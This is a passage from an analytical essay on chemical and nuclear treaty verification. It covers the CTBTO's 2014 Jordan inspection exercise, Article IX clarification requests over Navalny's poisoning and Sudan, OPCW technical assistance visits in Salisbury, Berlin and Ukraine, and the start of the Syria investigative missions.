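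The update gives more detail on problems outside the training ground. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use. Another 107 had no radio frequencies on file for the team to use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. The treaty requires states to supply all of this in advance. The OPCW also wanted agreements with governments to provide aircraft at short notice, which would have solved the workshop's problem of full flights. Most inspectors must leave after seven years, which makes it harder to retain experience of unusual missions, but the Director-General has been able to rehire former inspectors since November 2024.

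### The 2014 exercise in Jordan

The largest trial inspections have been held for the test-ban treaty. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, cannot carry out a real inspection until the treaty enters into force, so it stages fictional ones. From 3 November to 9 December 2014, it simulated an almost complete on-site inspection beside the Dead Sea. Mackby, who followed the exercise as a technical observer, describes it in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (2015).

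In the scenario, monitoring stations record a magnitude 4 tremor in the imaginary state of Maridia on 28 October, and then xenon-133, a radioactive gas that a nuclear explosion produces. A neighbour, Alluvia, requests an inspection. Maridia replies that the tremor was an earthquake and the xenon came from a factory making medical isotopes. Forty inspectors with 150 tonnes of equipment had 30 days to search 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows. A real inspection could last 130 days.

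The inspectors used photographs and flights to mark 29 areas of interest, and within ten days narrowed their search to two. At one of them, a new stone platform stood near a locked door in a hillside. An inspector was wiping a pipe for traces when its cap came off in his hand. The hinge was broken, but Maridia demanded an explanation and threatened to keep the team away if it happened again. The next day, the inspectors hoped to bring in heavy drills, but Maridia's representative said permission would normally take three weeks.

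The other area was an old quarry. When Maridia saw the inspectors' interest, it invoked the test-ban treaty's version of managed access, which lets a state close off up to four square kilometres. The inspectors could still see a pipe with wires coming out of it, cracked buildings and freshly ploughed ground. Satellite pictures showed that someone had improved the road since September. Maridia delayed the drills by a few days, but they arrived on 26 November. Gas samples from the quarry soon tested positive for xenon and argon-37. Maridia could perhaps blame the argon on the limestone, but it had no good explanation for the xenon.

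The inspectors had found the right place but were slow to find another radioactive trace there, iodine-131. Experts told Mackby that some inspectors had missed obvious signs, that they should have taken more samples, and that a camera and some radiation detectors had failed. The head of the evaluation team nevertheless judged the exercise a success "on its own terms", according to the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*.

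The organisers of the Jordan exercise had set off three chemical explosions to produce the tremors, and had injected radioactive gas into some samples before the laboratory tested them. The exercise therefore tested whether a team could choose the right spot and analyse samples from it, but not whether enough gas would have reached the surface. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days, so only about 2% of it would have remained when the drills arrived, 29 days after the supposed explosion. About 56% of the argon-37 would have remained, which is one reason the inspectors brought a portable argon laboratory, the only one in the world.

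The exercise cost about $20 million, and the European Union and ten countries contributed half of that in money and other help. The CTBTO did not attempt another on this scale for 12 years. It scheduled the next one for 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia, with about 250 experts, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

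## Formal requests for clarification: Navalny and Sudan

A state that suspects a breach can start with written questions instead of inspectors. Article IX of the CWC gives every party the right to demand an explanation from another, which must answer within ten days. Russia and a group of European governments have questioned each other since 2020 about Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. The United States and Sudan have argued since 2025 over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war.

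### From a letter to a special session

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states "should, whenever possible" first try to resolve their doubts by consulting each other. Consultation is advised but not required, since the same sentence preserves the right to request a challenge inspection. If consultation does not resolve the doubts, the accusing state can take a series of increasingly formal steps.

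| Step | Paragraph | Who can start it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to the other state | 2 | Any party | Reply within 10 days |
| Request through the Executive Council | 4(a) to (c) | Any party | Council forwards it within 24 hours; reply within 10 days of receipt |
| Request for further clarification | 4(d) | The accuser, if it finds the reply inadequate | None |
| Group of experts | 4(e) | The Council | None |
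| Special session of the Council | 4(f) | The accuser, if still dissatisfied | None |
| Special session of all parties | 7 | Any party, with enough support | 60 days after the request to the Council, or sooner if urgent |

A state replying to a direct request must give enough information to answer the doubt and explain how that information resolves it, but no one is responsible for ruling on whether the reply does so. When a request goes through the Council, the Council only "takes note" of the reply and passes it to the accusing state, which decides whether it is adequate. The accused state must answer by a firm deadline, but there is almost no outside check on the content of its reply.

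Convening the group of experts is the only step before the special sessions that involves anyone neutral. Its members come from the Technical Secretariat, or from elsewhere if the Secretariat has no suitable staff. They examine "all available information" and write a factual report, but paragraph 4 gives them no right to enter the accused state. At a special session, the Council or the Conference may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.

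Paragraph 5 also lets a state ask the Council to clear up doubts about its own conduct, which might be useful to a government that thinks it has been falsely accused. Paragraph 2 allows any two states to arrange an inspection between themselves, on terms they choose.

### The first Navalny exchange

Navalny fell ill in Siberia on 20 August 2020. A chartered plane took him from Omsk to Berlin, where German military chemists found a nerve agent of the Novichok group in his samples. Russia, the accused state, invoked Article IX on 23 September, giving Germany ten days to hand over "the results of analyses, biomaterials, and other clinical samples", according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. Paragraph 2 of the article covers any matter that a state believes raises a doubt about compliance, so an accused state can use it to demand its accuser's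 evidence.

On 5 October 2021, the United Kingdom put its own questions to Russia with the support of 44 other states. The arms control researchers Meier and Kelle (2021) list four of them: what Russia had done about the incident in light of its treaty obligations, what its investigations had concluded, what it would do next, and how its planned cooperation with the OPCW was going.

In their questions, the sponsors suggested that Russia might have failed in its duty under Article VII to enforce the ban on chemical weapons within its borders. Meier and Kelle point out that the sponsors did not accuse Russia of breaking the ban itself. Russia could have replied with an account of a criminal investigation, even an inconclusive one, without admitting that the state had poisoned anyone.

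Russia replied two days later with a 235-page document and its own questions for Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The document included correspondence with the OPCW, news articles and parliamentary questions from the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. Meier and Kelle saw the British request as an open hand and called the reply "a Russian closed fist".

The four governments answered on 18 October. France said that Russia was responsible for investigating a crime committed on its territory "using a nerve agent developed by Russia", and Sweden referred questions about the chemical's formula to Germany, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021). Germany referred Russia to the OPCW's report on the case, but Russia said the report lacked the formula because Germany had insisted on removing it. "The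 snake has bitten its own tail", Russian diplomats complained in the Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021). They acknowledged that the replies had arrived on time but called them "bereft of substance".

Russia's complaint about the formula has some merit. A government that asks what poison was found in its citizen should not have to ask three addressees, only to receive a redacted page. But if France was right about who had developed the agent, Russia hardly needed the formula. Most of Russia's other questions concerned matters such as who had travelled on the plane to Berlin and whether one of Navalny's colleagues had links to British intelligence. Answers to those questions would have done little to help other states understand how a nerve agent had got into him.

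Britain sent another note on 5 November. Russia responded ten days later by repeating its questions and quoting the treaty's requirement for sufficient information (Russian Federation, *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Ninth Session*, 2021). The sponsors did not take the further steps available through the Council. Meier and Kelle had described those steps but also warned that the rift might grow until Russia threatened to leave the treaty.

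More than four years later, in March 2026, the European Union (2026) told the Council that the world "still awaits a credible response from Russia" about the 2020 poisoning. At the same session Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said his government was still waiting for a substantive answer from the four states. He added that Russia had sent Britain more than 60 notes about the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, in Salisbury, and that Britain had ignored most of them.

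### Epibatidine

Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Almost exactly two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that analyses of samples from his body had "conclusively confirmed" the presence of epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison frogs. They said poisoning was "highly likely" the cause of death and that only the Russian state had the means and motive, according to Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*.

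Russia dismissed the accusation as "absurd insinuations" but said it was ready for an expert discussion based on facts, as reported in Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). The Director-General at the time, Fernando Arias, told the five states in a letter of 2 March that the CWC applied, although a poison that comes from an animal might seem to belong under the BWC. He explained his reasons to the Council eight days later, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Under the CWC, any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. Two other natural poisons, ricin and saxitoxin, are already on the treaty's strictest list. Arias added that states could also take the case to the BWC.

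Arias seems clearly right on the law. Barry de Vries, a lawyer at the University of Giessen, explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) that the five states chose the CWC because, unlike the BWC, it has an organisation that can investigate. He also thinks the poison probably came from a laboratory. Arias noted that the frogs stop producing it in captivity, and that chemists have been able to make it since the 1990s, when researchers hoped to turn it into a painkiller. They gave up because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. The poison is more toxic than the nerve agent VX.

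On 5 March the five states sent a joint request through the Council under paragraph 4. This was a stronger step than the direct questions of 2021, and it came with a much stronger accusation. On 11 March Germany's deputy ambassador told the Council, "We know now: Russia poisoned Alexei Navalny not once, but twice". He said the case showed that Russia had a second undeclared chemical weapons programme besides Novichok (Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*).

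Russia used this certainty to challenge the request. In *Выступление Постоянного представителя Российской Федерации при ОЗХО В.Е.Тарабрина*, Tarabrin (2026) argued that paragraph 4 exists to clarify doubtful situations, while the five states were making an open accusation and demanding a confession. He called the request a provocation and an abuse of the treaty. However, paragraph 4 applies to any "concern about possible non-compliance", and a government can hold a strong suspicion and still want to hear the answer, even if it looks odd to ask about something it claims to know already. Restricting the procedure to undecided states would also tend to exclude those with the best evidence.

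His complaints about the evidence are harder to dismiss. The five states had not explained where or how they obtained the samples, who took them, or how they reached the laboratories, and had not released the results. In the general debate Tarabrin said nothing showed an unbroken chain of custody, and he suggested that someone might have added synthetic epibatidine to the samples while they were in the West. The five governments may well have been protecting whoever got the samples out of Russia, but other states had to take their word for a finding on which the whole accusation rested.

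Russia's alternative explanation is weaker. Tarabrin said that Russia had no motive because Navalny was in prison and already out of public life, whereas hostile intelligence services could use a martyr. He also said that chemists had developed about 50 ways to make epibatidine and that companies in several Western countries sell it. If that is right, possession of the toxin does not single out Russia, but it does not rule Russia out either, and Navalny died in a Russian prison, where the state controlled who could reach him.

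Russia delivered its formal reply on 13 March, eight days after the request and within the time limit, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). The Council's chairman, the German ambassador, circulated it the same day. Germany was one of the five accusers, but under paragraph 4 the Council makes no decision at this stage.

France wrote to the Council again on 4 May about the request and the Russian reply (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026)). That was the 60th day after the request, the first day on which paragraph 7 allows a special session of all parties even if the matter is not urgent. The date may be a coincidence. The chairman circulated the French note without saying whether it was a formal request for further clarification.

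The next measures came from outside the OPCW. On 3 July the European Union sanctioned six Russian scientists and researchers whom it linked to developing epibatidine as a weapon, according to Eunews' *The EU Council imposes sanctions on six people involved in Navalny's poisoning* (2026). Britain sanctioned two Russian research staff.

Five days later Tarabrin told the Council that Russia had answered all the questions on time and "in the same style" in which its opponents asked them (RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026)). Lenta.ru's *Россия ответила на обвинения в применении химоружия* (2026) reported that in late November his deputy was still saying Russia's accusers had no convincing evidence.

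### Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In April 2025 the United States determined under a 1991 American law that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. The United States imposed sanctions in June 2025 and added more on 20 July 2026, including a ban on flights to and from the United States by Sudan's state-owned airlines (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*).

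Sudan denied the charge and set up a national committee to investigate it. In May 2025 the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, said the committee was to report "immediately". In March 2026 the British ambassador told the Council that Sudan must release its findings "without further delay" (Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). The Council received an interim report in July 2026. The committee said it had found no material, technical or documentary evidence of chemical weapons use "in the locations examined".

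The American ambassador, Nicole Shampaine, replied that "domestic bureaucratic mechanisms" were no substitute for independent verification, and called on Sudan to give the OPCW's staff unhindered access. This is a fair objection to treating the committee's report as final, since the government was investigating its own army. But there was nothing improper about having a committee, because the treaty requires every party to be able to investigate alleged chemical attacks itself, as Arias had reminded the Council in March. Sudan also said that it had never meant the committee to replace international procedures and was ready to work with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026).

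Sudan's foreign ministry said it had invited American experts to check the allegations on the ground, and complained that the United States had not responded. Paragraph 2 allows such a visit. It would have given the United States a chance to show its evidence, or to embarrass Sudan if the experts were denied access. But states friendly to Sudan might not have trusted an American finding of guilt, and if the experts had found nothing, others might have wondered whether the two governments had made a deal.

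The public American case also lacked detail. The United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*, delivered to the Council in March 2026, included no location, no chemical and no date more precise than 2024. The United States asked Sudan to declare its production facilities and chemical munitions so that the OPCW could verify their destruction. A government without chemical weapons would have nothing to declare, so it could only give outsiders access and hope they believed what they saw.

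By March, the two states were in what Arias described as a dialogue under Article IX, with the Council overseeing it. His staff had not received "any sufficiently substantiated request" to do more. To clear its name, Sudan could invite a technical assistance visit or ask the Council for help under paragraph 5. The United States could request a challenge inspection. Both governments said they wanted the facts established, and either could involve the OPCW without waiting for the other.

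In September 2026, press investigations added allegations of a hidden stockpile of chlorine weapons. On 23 November Dallafior, by then Director-General, told the Conference that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help to look into the reports. She said several states had now requested clarification under Article IX, without naming them, and urged any government with information to share it with her staff. Sputnik reported her remarks in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026).

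Sudan told the same meeting that its committee had "initiated the necessary measures" to verify the allegations. *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), the state news agency's account of the speech, carried by allAfrica, does not mention Sudan accepting Dallafior's offer. An offer of technical help does not give experts a right of entry, because Sudan can decline it, or accept it and negotiate over where they may go.

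Sudan is also about to lose its seat on the Council. On 24 November the Conference approved the African members for the term beginning in May 2027, with Tanzania and Tunisia replacing Sudan and Rwanda, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026). The United States had warned in March that it would "revisit" its approach to Sudan's seat if the matter dragged on. The change could plausibly be a penalty, but it could also be ordinary rotation, since Rwanda lost its seat at the same time without facing any such accusation.

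### The steps that states have left unused

By the end of November 2026, states had requested clarification directly and through the Council. There was no public sign that the Council had set up a group of experts over Navalny or Sudan, or that either dispute had led to a special session under Article IX. The replies had not settled who poisoned Navalny or whether Sudan's army used chemical weapons. The clearest result was Arias's ruling that epibatidine falls under the CWC, which he gave in his answer to the five states' letter, before they made their formal request.

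The replies are still of some use because they commit a government to a public position. Sudan, for instance, has told every other party that its committee found no evidence in the places it examined. If inspectors later find a chemical agent in samples from those places, Sudan will have to explain why its own investigators missed it.

A group of experts would be the obvious next step, but it might make the accusers uncomfortable as well as the accused. In the Navalny case, the experts would want the laboratory results and an account of how the samples left Russia. In Sudan's case, they would want whatever intelligence supports the American determination. A government that will not share this material with the Council may prefer to keep requesting clarification.

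Setting up the group would require the Council's ordinary two-thirds majority, so 14 members could block it by voting against or abstaining. Paragraph 4 does not bar the accused state from voting, as the rules for challenge inspections do. Sudan can therefore vote on its own case until its Council term ends in May 2027.

Under Article VIII, a special session of all parties needs the support of a third of the membership, currently 65 states. The British request in 2021 had the support of 45 states, including Britain. The five governments that took up the case again in 2026 would need 60 more to convene a session.

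## Technical assistance visits: Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine

A government that wants the OPCW's experts to examine evidence of a chemical attack usually asks for a technical assistance visit. The legal basis is Article VIII, paragraph 38(e) of the CWC, under which the Technical Secretariat gives states "technical assistance and technical evaluation" in carrying out the treaty, including evaluation of scheduled and unscheduled chemicals, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). Some of this work is routine. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) mentions visits to help states decide how to declare a facility.

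Under paragraph 38(e), a state that has evidence of a possible chemical attack, such as a poisoned patient or a spent grenade, can ask for help without accusing another state. The Director-General then sends a team, which requires neither a Council vote nor the suspected state's consent. The visit can also happen quickly. Germany asked for help on 4 September 2020 and the team arrived the next day, whereas a state facing a challenge inspection can keep inspectors out for five days after learning where they want to go.

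The drawback is that the team sees only what the requesting state can show it. It may identify the poison used in Salisbury, but it has no right to enter a laboratory in another country where the poison may have been made. The requesting state also chooses the question. In 2018, Britain asked the team to identify a chemical. In 2020, Germany limited the team to taking samples from one patient and gave it no other information.

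### From sample to report

The best evidence comes from samples that the OPCW's team collects itself. In Salisbury, the team checked the patients' identities against official photo documents, took their blood, and sampled places where contamination was likely to remain. It sealed the samples and brought them to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands under a full chain of custody.

That laboratory divides each sample into portions called splits. The host state may receive one, and others go to designated laboratories. Trapp explains that a designated laboratory must be accredited for the type of analysis and regularly pass the OPCW's proficiency tests. One network handles environmental samples and another handles blood, urine and tissue.

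The OPCW gives the real samples new codes before sending them out, and prepares control samples. A laboratory that reported nerve agent in a clean control would expose its own mistake. At least two laboratories independently analyse each kind of sample. The OPCW does not tell states which laboratories it has chosen, making it harder for governments to pressure them.

Investigators also take control samples in the field, such as soil from ten metres away, to see whether a chemical is concentrated around a suspect object or present throughout the area.

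The full report goes to the requesting state, which decides whether other states may read it. Britain and Germany released public summaries, and Ukraine released full reports. A report may identify the chemical and describe how the sample reached the laboratory, but it does not identify who used the chemical.

### Salisbury and Amesbury

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey, in Salisbury. British scientists identified it as a Novichok, one of a group of agents that Soviet chemists developed. Britain gave Russia less than two days to explain. Trapp notes that this demand did not follow Article IX, which allows ten days for a reply, and that Britain alluded to an undeclared part of Russia's chemical weapons programme but never formally pursued this at the OPCW.

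Britain asked the OPCW to check its chemical analysis. An advance team arrived on 19 March, and the full team worked from 21 to 23 March. The team took its own samples and asked for splits of the British samples so that it could compare the results. Two designated laboratories received the environmental samples, and another two received the blood samples.

While the laboratories were still working, Russia called for a joint investigation with Britain. On 4 April the Council voted on a proposal from Russia, China and Iran. It needed 28 votes but received six, with 15 members opposed and 17 abstaining. Britain objected that a suspect should not help run the inquiry. That objection seems right for the criminal case, but the OPCW's work was separate from the police investigation, and the OPCW told the Council that no state was taking part in the technical work. Britain did have an expert present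 when the OPCW split the samples.

The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), dated 12 April, confirmed the British finding about the chemical's identity. It did not name the chemical, but said that the full report, available to every state party, gave its name and structure. The UK government's *Salisbury incident* statement called it a "military grade nerve agent – a Novichok".

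The sample was also very pure. That suggests a skilled chemist made it, but it makes the source harder to trace, because impurities can reveal how someone made a chemical and whether two samples came from the same batch.

This became important after 30 June, when the same agent poisoned Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess in nearby Amesbury. Sturgess died. On 13 July Britain asked for another visit, and the team came from 15 to 18 July. It took blood from Rowley, with his consent, and attended Sturgess's post-mortem, where it collected tissue with the consent of her next of kin. It returned on 13 August to sample a small bottle that police had found in Rowley's house.

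The bottle held the agent at a concentration of 97–98%, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) on Amesbury. The laboratories established that it was the same chemical as in Salisbury, but could not tell whether it came from the same batch, because nobody knew how the bottle had been stored and weather had affected the Salisbury samples. The police had other ways to connect the two poisonings.

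### Navalny in Berlin

Germany's military laboratory had already reported finding a Novichok nerve agent when Germany asked the OPCW for a visit over Alexei Navalny. French and Swedish laboratories confirmed the result later in September 2020. On 6 September, 17 days after Navalny fell ill, the OPCW's team watched staff at Berlin's Charité hospital take his blood and urine. The samples stayed at the OPCW's laboratory until 11 September, when Germany asked for them to be sent to two designated laboratories.

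The delay may have been related to consent. The OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny* states that the team collected the samples after receiving his consent, but McLeish's *Use of novichok agents* reports that doctors kept him in an induced coma until 7 September. Perhaps someone consented on his behalf, or he agreed to the analysis after he woke up.

Both laboratories found signs of a cholinesterase inhibitor, a chemical that blocks an enzyme the body needs to switch off nerve signals. Some farm insecticides work the same way, so this finding alone would not have established that Navalny was poisoned with a weapon. But according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020), the traces in his blood and urine resembled chemicals in two entries that states had recently added to the CWC's strictest schedule. McLeish identifies both entries as Novichoks. The poison was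 a variant not listed in that schedule.

*Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (Maire, 2022), a report for a Council of Europe committee, counts five separate tests, which matches the three national laboratories plus the OPCW's two. Because their results agree, a laboratory error is very unlikely, although all five laboratories tested samples taken after Navalny had left Russia.

### The visit to Russia that did not happen

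Russia also had samples, which doctors in Omsk had taken before Navalny flew to Berlin. Russian medical authorities said they had found no cholinesterase inhibitor in his blood. Russia demanded Germany's evidence under Article IX, and then on 1 October 2020 asked the OPCW to send experts under paragraph 38(e). According to the OPCW (2020), Arias, then Director-General, replied the next day that a team could leave at short notice and asked what kind of expertise Russia wanted.

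The OPCW and Russia disagree about why no team went. The OPCW says it was ready to send one if Russia met the necessary legal requirements and Navalny consented to the team seeing his medical file and the samples Russia held. It says it took the same approach with Germany.

The Delegation of the Russian Federation to the OPCW (2021) says it wanted Russian and OPCW experts to analyse the Omsk samples together and compare the results with those from Berlin, which would have helped show where the chemical had entered Navalny's body. In the Russian account, the Secretariat rejected the proposed arrangements, imposed conditions meant for investigations of chemical weapons use, and refused to disclose the formula because the analysis belonged to Germany. According to McLeish, Russia told the OPCW on 16 December that it did not want the visit to proceed. Three months later, Russia insisted that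 it had never withdrawn its proposal and had only said that it was "no longer relevant".

Russia could reasonably expect to confine the OPCW team to a set of samples, since Germany had been allowed to confine it to a single hospital patient. But Germany did not ask to analyse the samples taken from the patient jointly with the OPCW. If Russian scientists had shared the work, other governments would have had less reason to trust the result than if two unnamed laboratories had done it alone. The condition about consent also seems fair, because the OPCW had sought consent in both Amesbury and Berlin.

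It is a pity that the visit failed, because the Omsk samples could have settled much of the dispute. If designated laboratories had found the nerve agent in them, Russia could hardly have kept suggesting that it appeared only after Navalny left the country. If they had found none in samples that were demonstrably his and in good condition, Russia's accusers would have had to explain why.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

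The visits to Ukraine began after its parliament ratified an agreement giving the OPCW's teams legal privileges and immunities, according to the Arms Control Association. The visits led to three reports on five incidents near the villages of Illinka and Mariivka, on the Ukrainian-held bank of the Dnipro.

| Date of report | Incidents | Samples | Where the laboratories found CS or related chemicals |
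|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2024 | Illinka, 20 September 2024 | One grenade, two of soil | In the grenade and the soil beside it; one laboratory also found a trace 10 metres away |
| 14 February 2025 | Mariivka, 2 October 2024; Illinka, 12 and 14 October 2024 | Four grenades, three of soil, two of vegetation | In all four grenades, and in soil and vegetation where they had lain |
| 20 June 2025 | Mariivka, 28 February 2025 | Two grenades, two of soil, two of vegetation, remains of a drone | In the grenades and the ground beside them; traces on the drone and 15 metres away |

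Ukrainian security service investigators, not the OPCW, collected all of these samples in the field between one and seven days after each incident, and handed them over later. The OPCW team therefore had to work out whether it could trust the investigators' chain of custody.

The team checked that the original seals were intact and compared the paperwork with videos of the sampling, often from several cameras. It examined the files' metadata, which recorded when and where the investigators had made them, and looked at messages on witnesses' phones. Over the three missions it held 17 interviews, with only the witness, the team and an interpreter present. It concluded each time that Ukraine had maintained the chain of custody.

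The team also recorded some problems with the evidence. One soldier had a photograph of the grenade from 2 October, but he had copied it to another device and the team could not verify its date. One type of camera showed the wrong time because changing its batteries had reset the clock, so the team relied on footage from other cameras. The OPCW (2025) report is more convincing because it includes these problems, since a team that wanted to please its hosts could have left them out.

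The incident of 28 February 2025 gives the best clue to who was responsible. A Ukrainian border guard told the team that he had intercepted the video from an approaching drone and recognised the power lines that cross the river from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia occupies. A colleague shot the drone down, and soldiers found two grenades beside the wreckage. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) includes a map of the area held by "the opposing side" but does not conclude that Russia sent the drone.

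The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reports that the Secretariat told the Council its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from", only at whether they had been found along the front line. The five incidents are a tiny sample, given that Ukraine's defence ministry had counted 9,905 uses of munitions containing hazardous chemicals by June 2025. The visits found CS rather than chloropicrin, the subject of the more serious allegations against Russia. This does not rule out Russian use of chloropicrin elsewhere, because Ukraine had asked the OPCW to examine tear gas grenades.

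### Ukraine asks for a culprit

On 7 July 2025 Ukraine asked the Director-General to take steps towards an independent mechanism to identify those responsible. The request appears in the *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 109th session* (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, 2025). In the same statement, Ukraine says that Russian factories make the RG-Vo grenades found in the trenches, that its own forces do not have them in service, and that a Russian unit posted a video of one being dropped from a drone. Ukraine has also named a Russian brigade commander as a suspect for allegedly ordering the use of tear gas in December 2023.

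The statement relies on a decision that states adopted in June 2018. Britain had campaigned for one after Salisbury. Trapp records that 82 states voted for it and 24 against. The decision orders work on attribution in Syria and allows the Director-General to provide technical expertise to any state that asks for help identifying perpetrators. Its opponents argue that it amounted to an amendment of the treaty. Britain disagrees, and in October 2025 Rampling urged the Secretariat to act "swiftly" under its existing mandates (*Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

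In November 2026 the Secretariat published, at Ukraine's request, a Ukrainian national report blaming Russian troops for the first Illinka incident, according to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*. Thirty-five countries and the European Union welcomed the 79-page report. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Tarabrin, the Russian ambassador, said it rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. The OPCW has said that Ukraine's handling of evidence meets its standards. This supports the claim that there was CS in the trench, but it does not make Ukraine's conclusion about who dropped it an OPCW finding.

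### Russia's turn to ask

On 7 July 2025, Russia requested a visit under paragraph 38(e), alleging chemical attacks by Ukraine. In March 2026 Tarabrin was still "counting on a positive response", according to TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*. By 11 November, Russia was hoping for a visit in 2027, according to Izvestia's *Москва рассчитывает на визит экспертов ОЗХО в 2027 году* (2026). Two weeks later, Sputnik reported Tarabrin's deputy as saying that the two sides were still discussing the visit.

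A wait of more than 16 months compares poorly with Germany's one-day wait in 2020, although a hospital in Berlin is much easier to visit than a battlefield.

Location may be another difficulty. Vesti.ru (2026) reported that in July 2026 Russia accused Ukraine of using chloropicrin in the Donetsk region in January and April of that year. Russia claims the region as its own, but most states regard it as Ukrainian. If the OPCW went there at Russia's invitation, Ukraine could object that the OPCW was treating occupied land as Russian. Russia could avoid this problem by bringing samples and witnesses to Moscow, but the team would then have to rely on Russian records of where the samples came from, much as it relied on Ukrainian records at Illinka.

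If the OPCW never goes, Russia will be able to say that only its opponents get visits. That complaint would damage the OPCW, whose findings are useful mainly because it is supposed to treat every member alike. The pause in operations that the OPCW announced for December 2026 will not make a visit easier to arrange.

### Should the accused take part?

Russia's most general objection is that an accused state has no part in the process. The OPCW does not ask that state for evidence or let it watch the sampling, and the state may never see the full report. The Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation to the OPCW (2021) complained that the Secretariat had not answered its request for any video of Navalny's samples being taken, split and sealed. Germany's original letter requesting the visit was classified until the OPCW (2021) published it in August 2021.

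The usual reply is that the accused state does not need to be present because the custody record and independent laboratories protect it. This reply is convincing for Salisbury. The team took its own samples, four laboratories analysed them, and Russia could read the chemical's name and structure in the full report. To fake the result, someone would have had to contaminate both the patients' blood and the sites before the team arrived, or corrupt laboratories whose names states did not know.

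It is less convincing for Navalny, because Russia did not get the formula. Germany may have had good reasons to withhold it, since publishing the structure of an unlisted nerve agent could help someone make the agent. But without the formula, Russian chemists could not check the analysis. The custody record began on 6 September, so it could not show where the poison had entered his body in August. To judge that, other states had to rely on his symptoms, the earlier tests and the fact that he fell ill on a flight inside Russia.

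The reply is weakest for Ukraine, where one side in a war collected the samples and supplied the witnesses. The OPCW's checks make later tampering unlikely, but they cannot rule out that someone put a grenade in the trench before the cameras arrived. There is no good evidence that anyone did. To fake the evidence, Ukraine would have had to stage five incidents and coach soldiers whom the OPCW then questioned alone. Still, the laboratory results would not settle the question for a government that distrusts Ukraine.

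The OPCW could meet part of the objection without giving the accused state a veto. It could invite an observer from a third country, acceptable to both sides, to watch it open and split the samples, as British and Ukrainian representatives have been able to do. It could also keep a sealed portion for another laboratory to test if the accused state disputes the result. A guilty state would probably raise other objections, but other states would give them less weight. Neither measure would have helped much with the grenades at Illinka and Mariivka, which lay in the open for up to a week before anyone sealed them in a bag.

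## Standing investigation teams in Syria

New reports of chemical attacks in Syria emerged in early 2014, a few months after the country joined the CWC. Any other party could have requested a challenge inspection. Instead, governments and the OPCW's leadership set up three investigative bodies that the treaty does not mention. The Fact-Finding Mission examined whether someone had used chemical weapons. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, and later the Investigation and Identification Team, tried to identify who had used them.

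On paper, investigators in Syria had stronger rights than a challenge inspection would have given them. In September 2013 the Security Council ordered Syria to give the OPCW "immediate and unfettered access" to any site or person it considered important. Syria could not shroud equipment or spend three days negotiating a perimeter, as it could have in a challenge inspection. But nobody enforced the order, and Assad's government refused entry to the team trying to identify culprits.

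With a standing team, governments also did not have to make a formal accusation after every attack. According to the OPCW (2022), the case of Kafr Zeita, a town in Hama province, began with public reports on 2 October 2016 of a chlorine attack the day before. Syria, the accused state, could also request investigations. In August 2016 it asked the Fact-Finding Mission to investigate a gas attack in Aleppo, and the OPCW (2016) sent a team in September and again in October.

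### The Fact-Finding Mission

Ahmet Üzümcü, then Director-General, set up the mission in April 2014 with Syria's agreement and without a vote. The Executive Council took note of its work in February 2015, and the Security Council backed it a month later. In his foreword to Trapp and Tang's *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (2021), Üzümcü concedes that the CWC did not specifically provide for such a mission but argues that it fitted the treaty's purpose.

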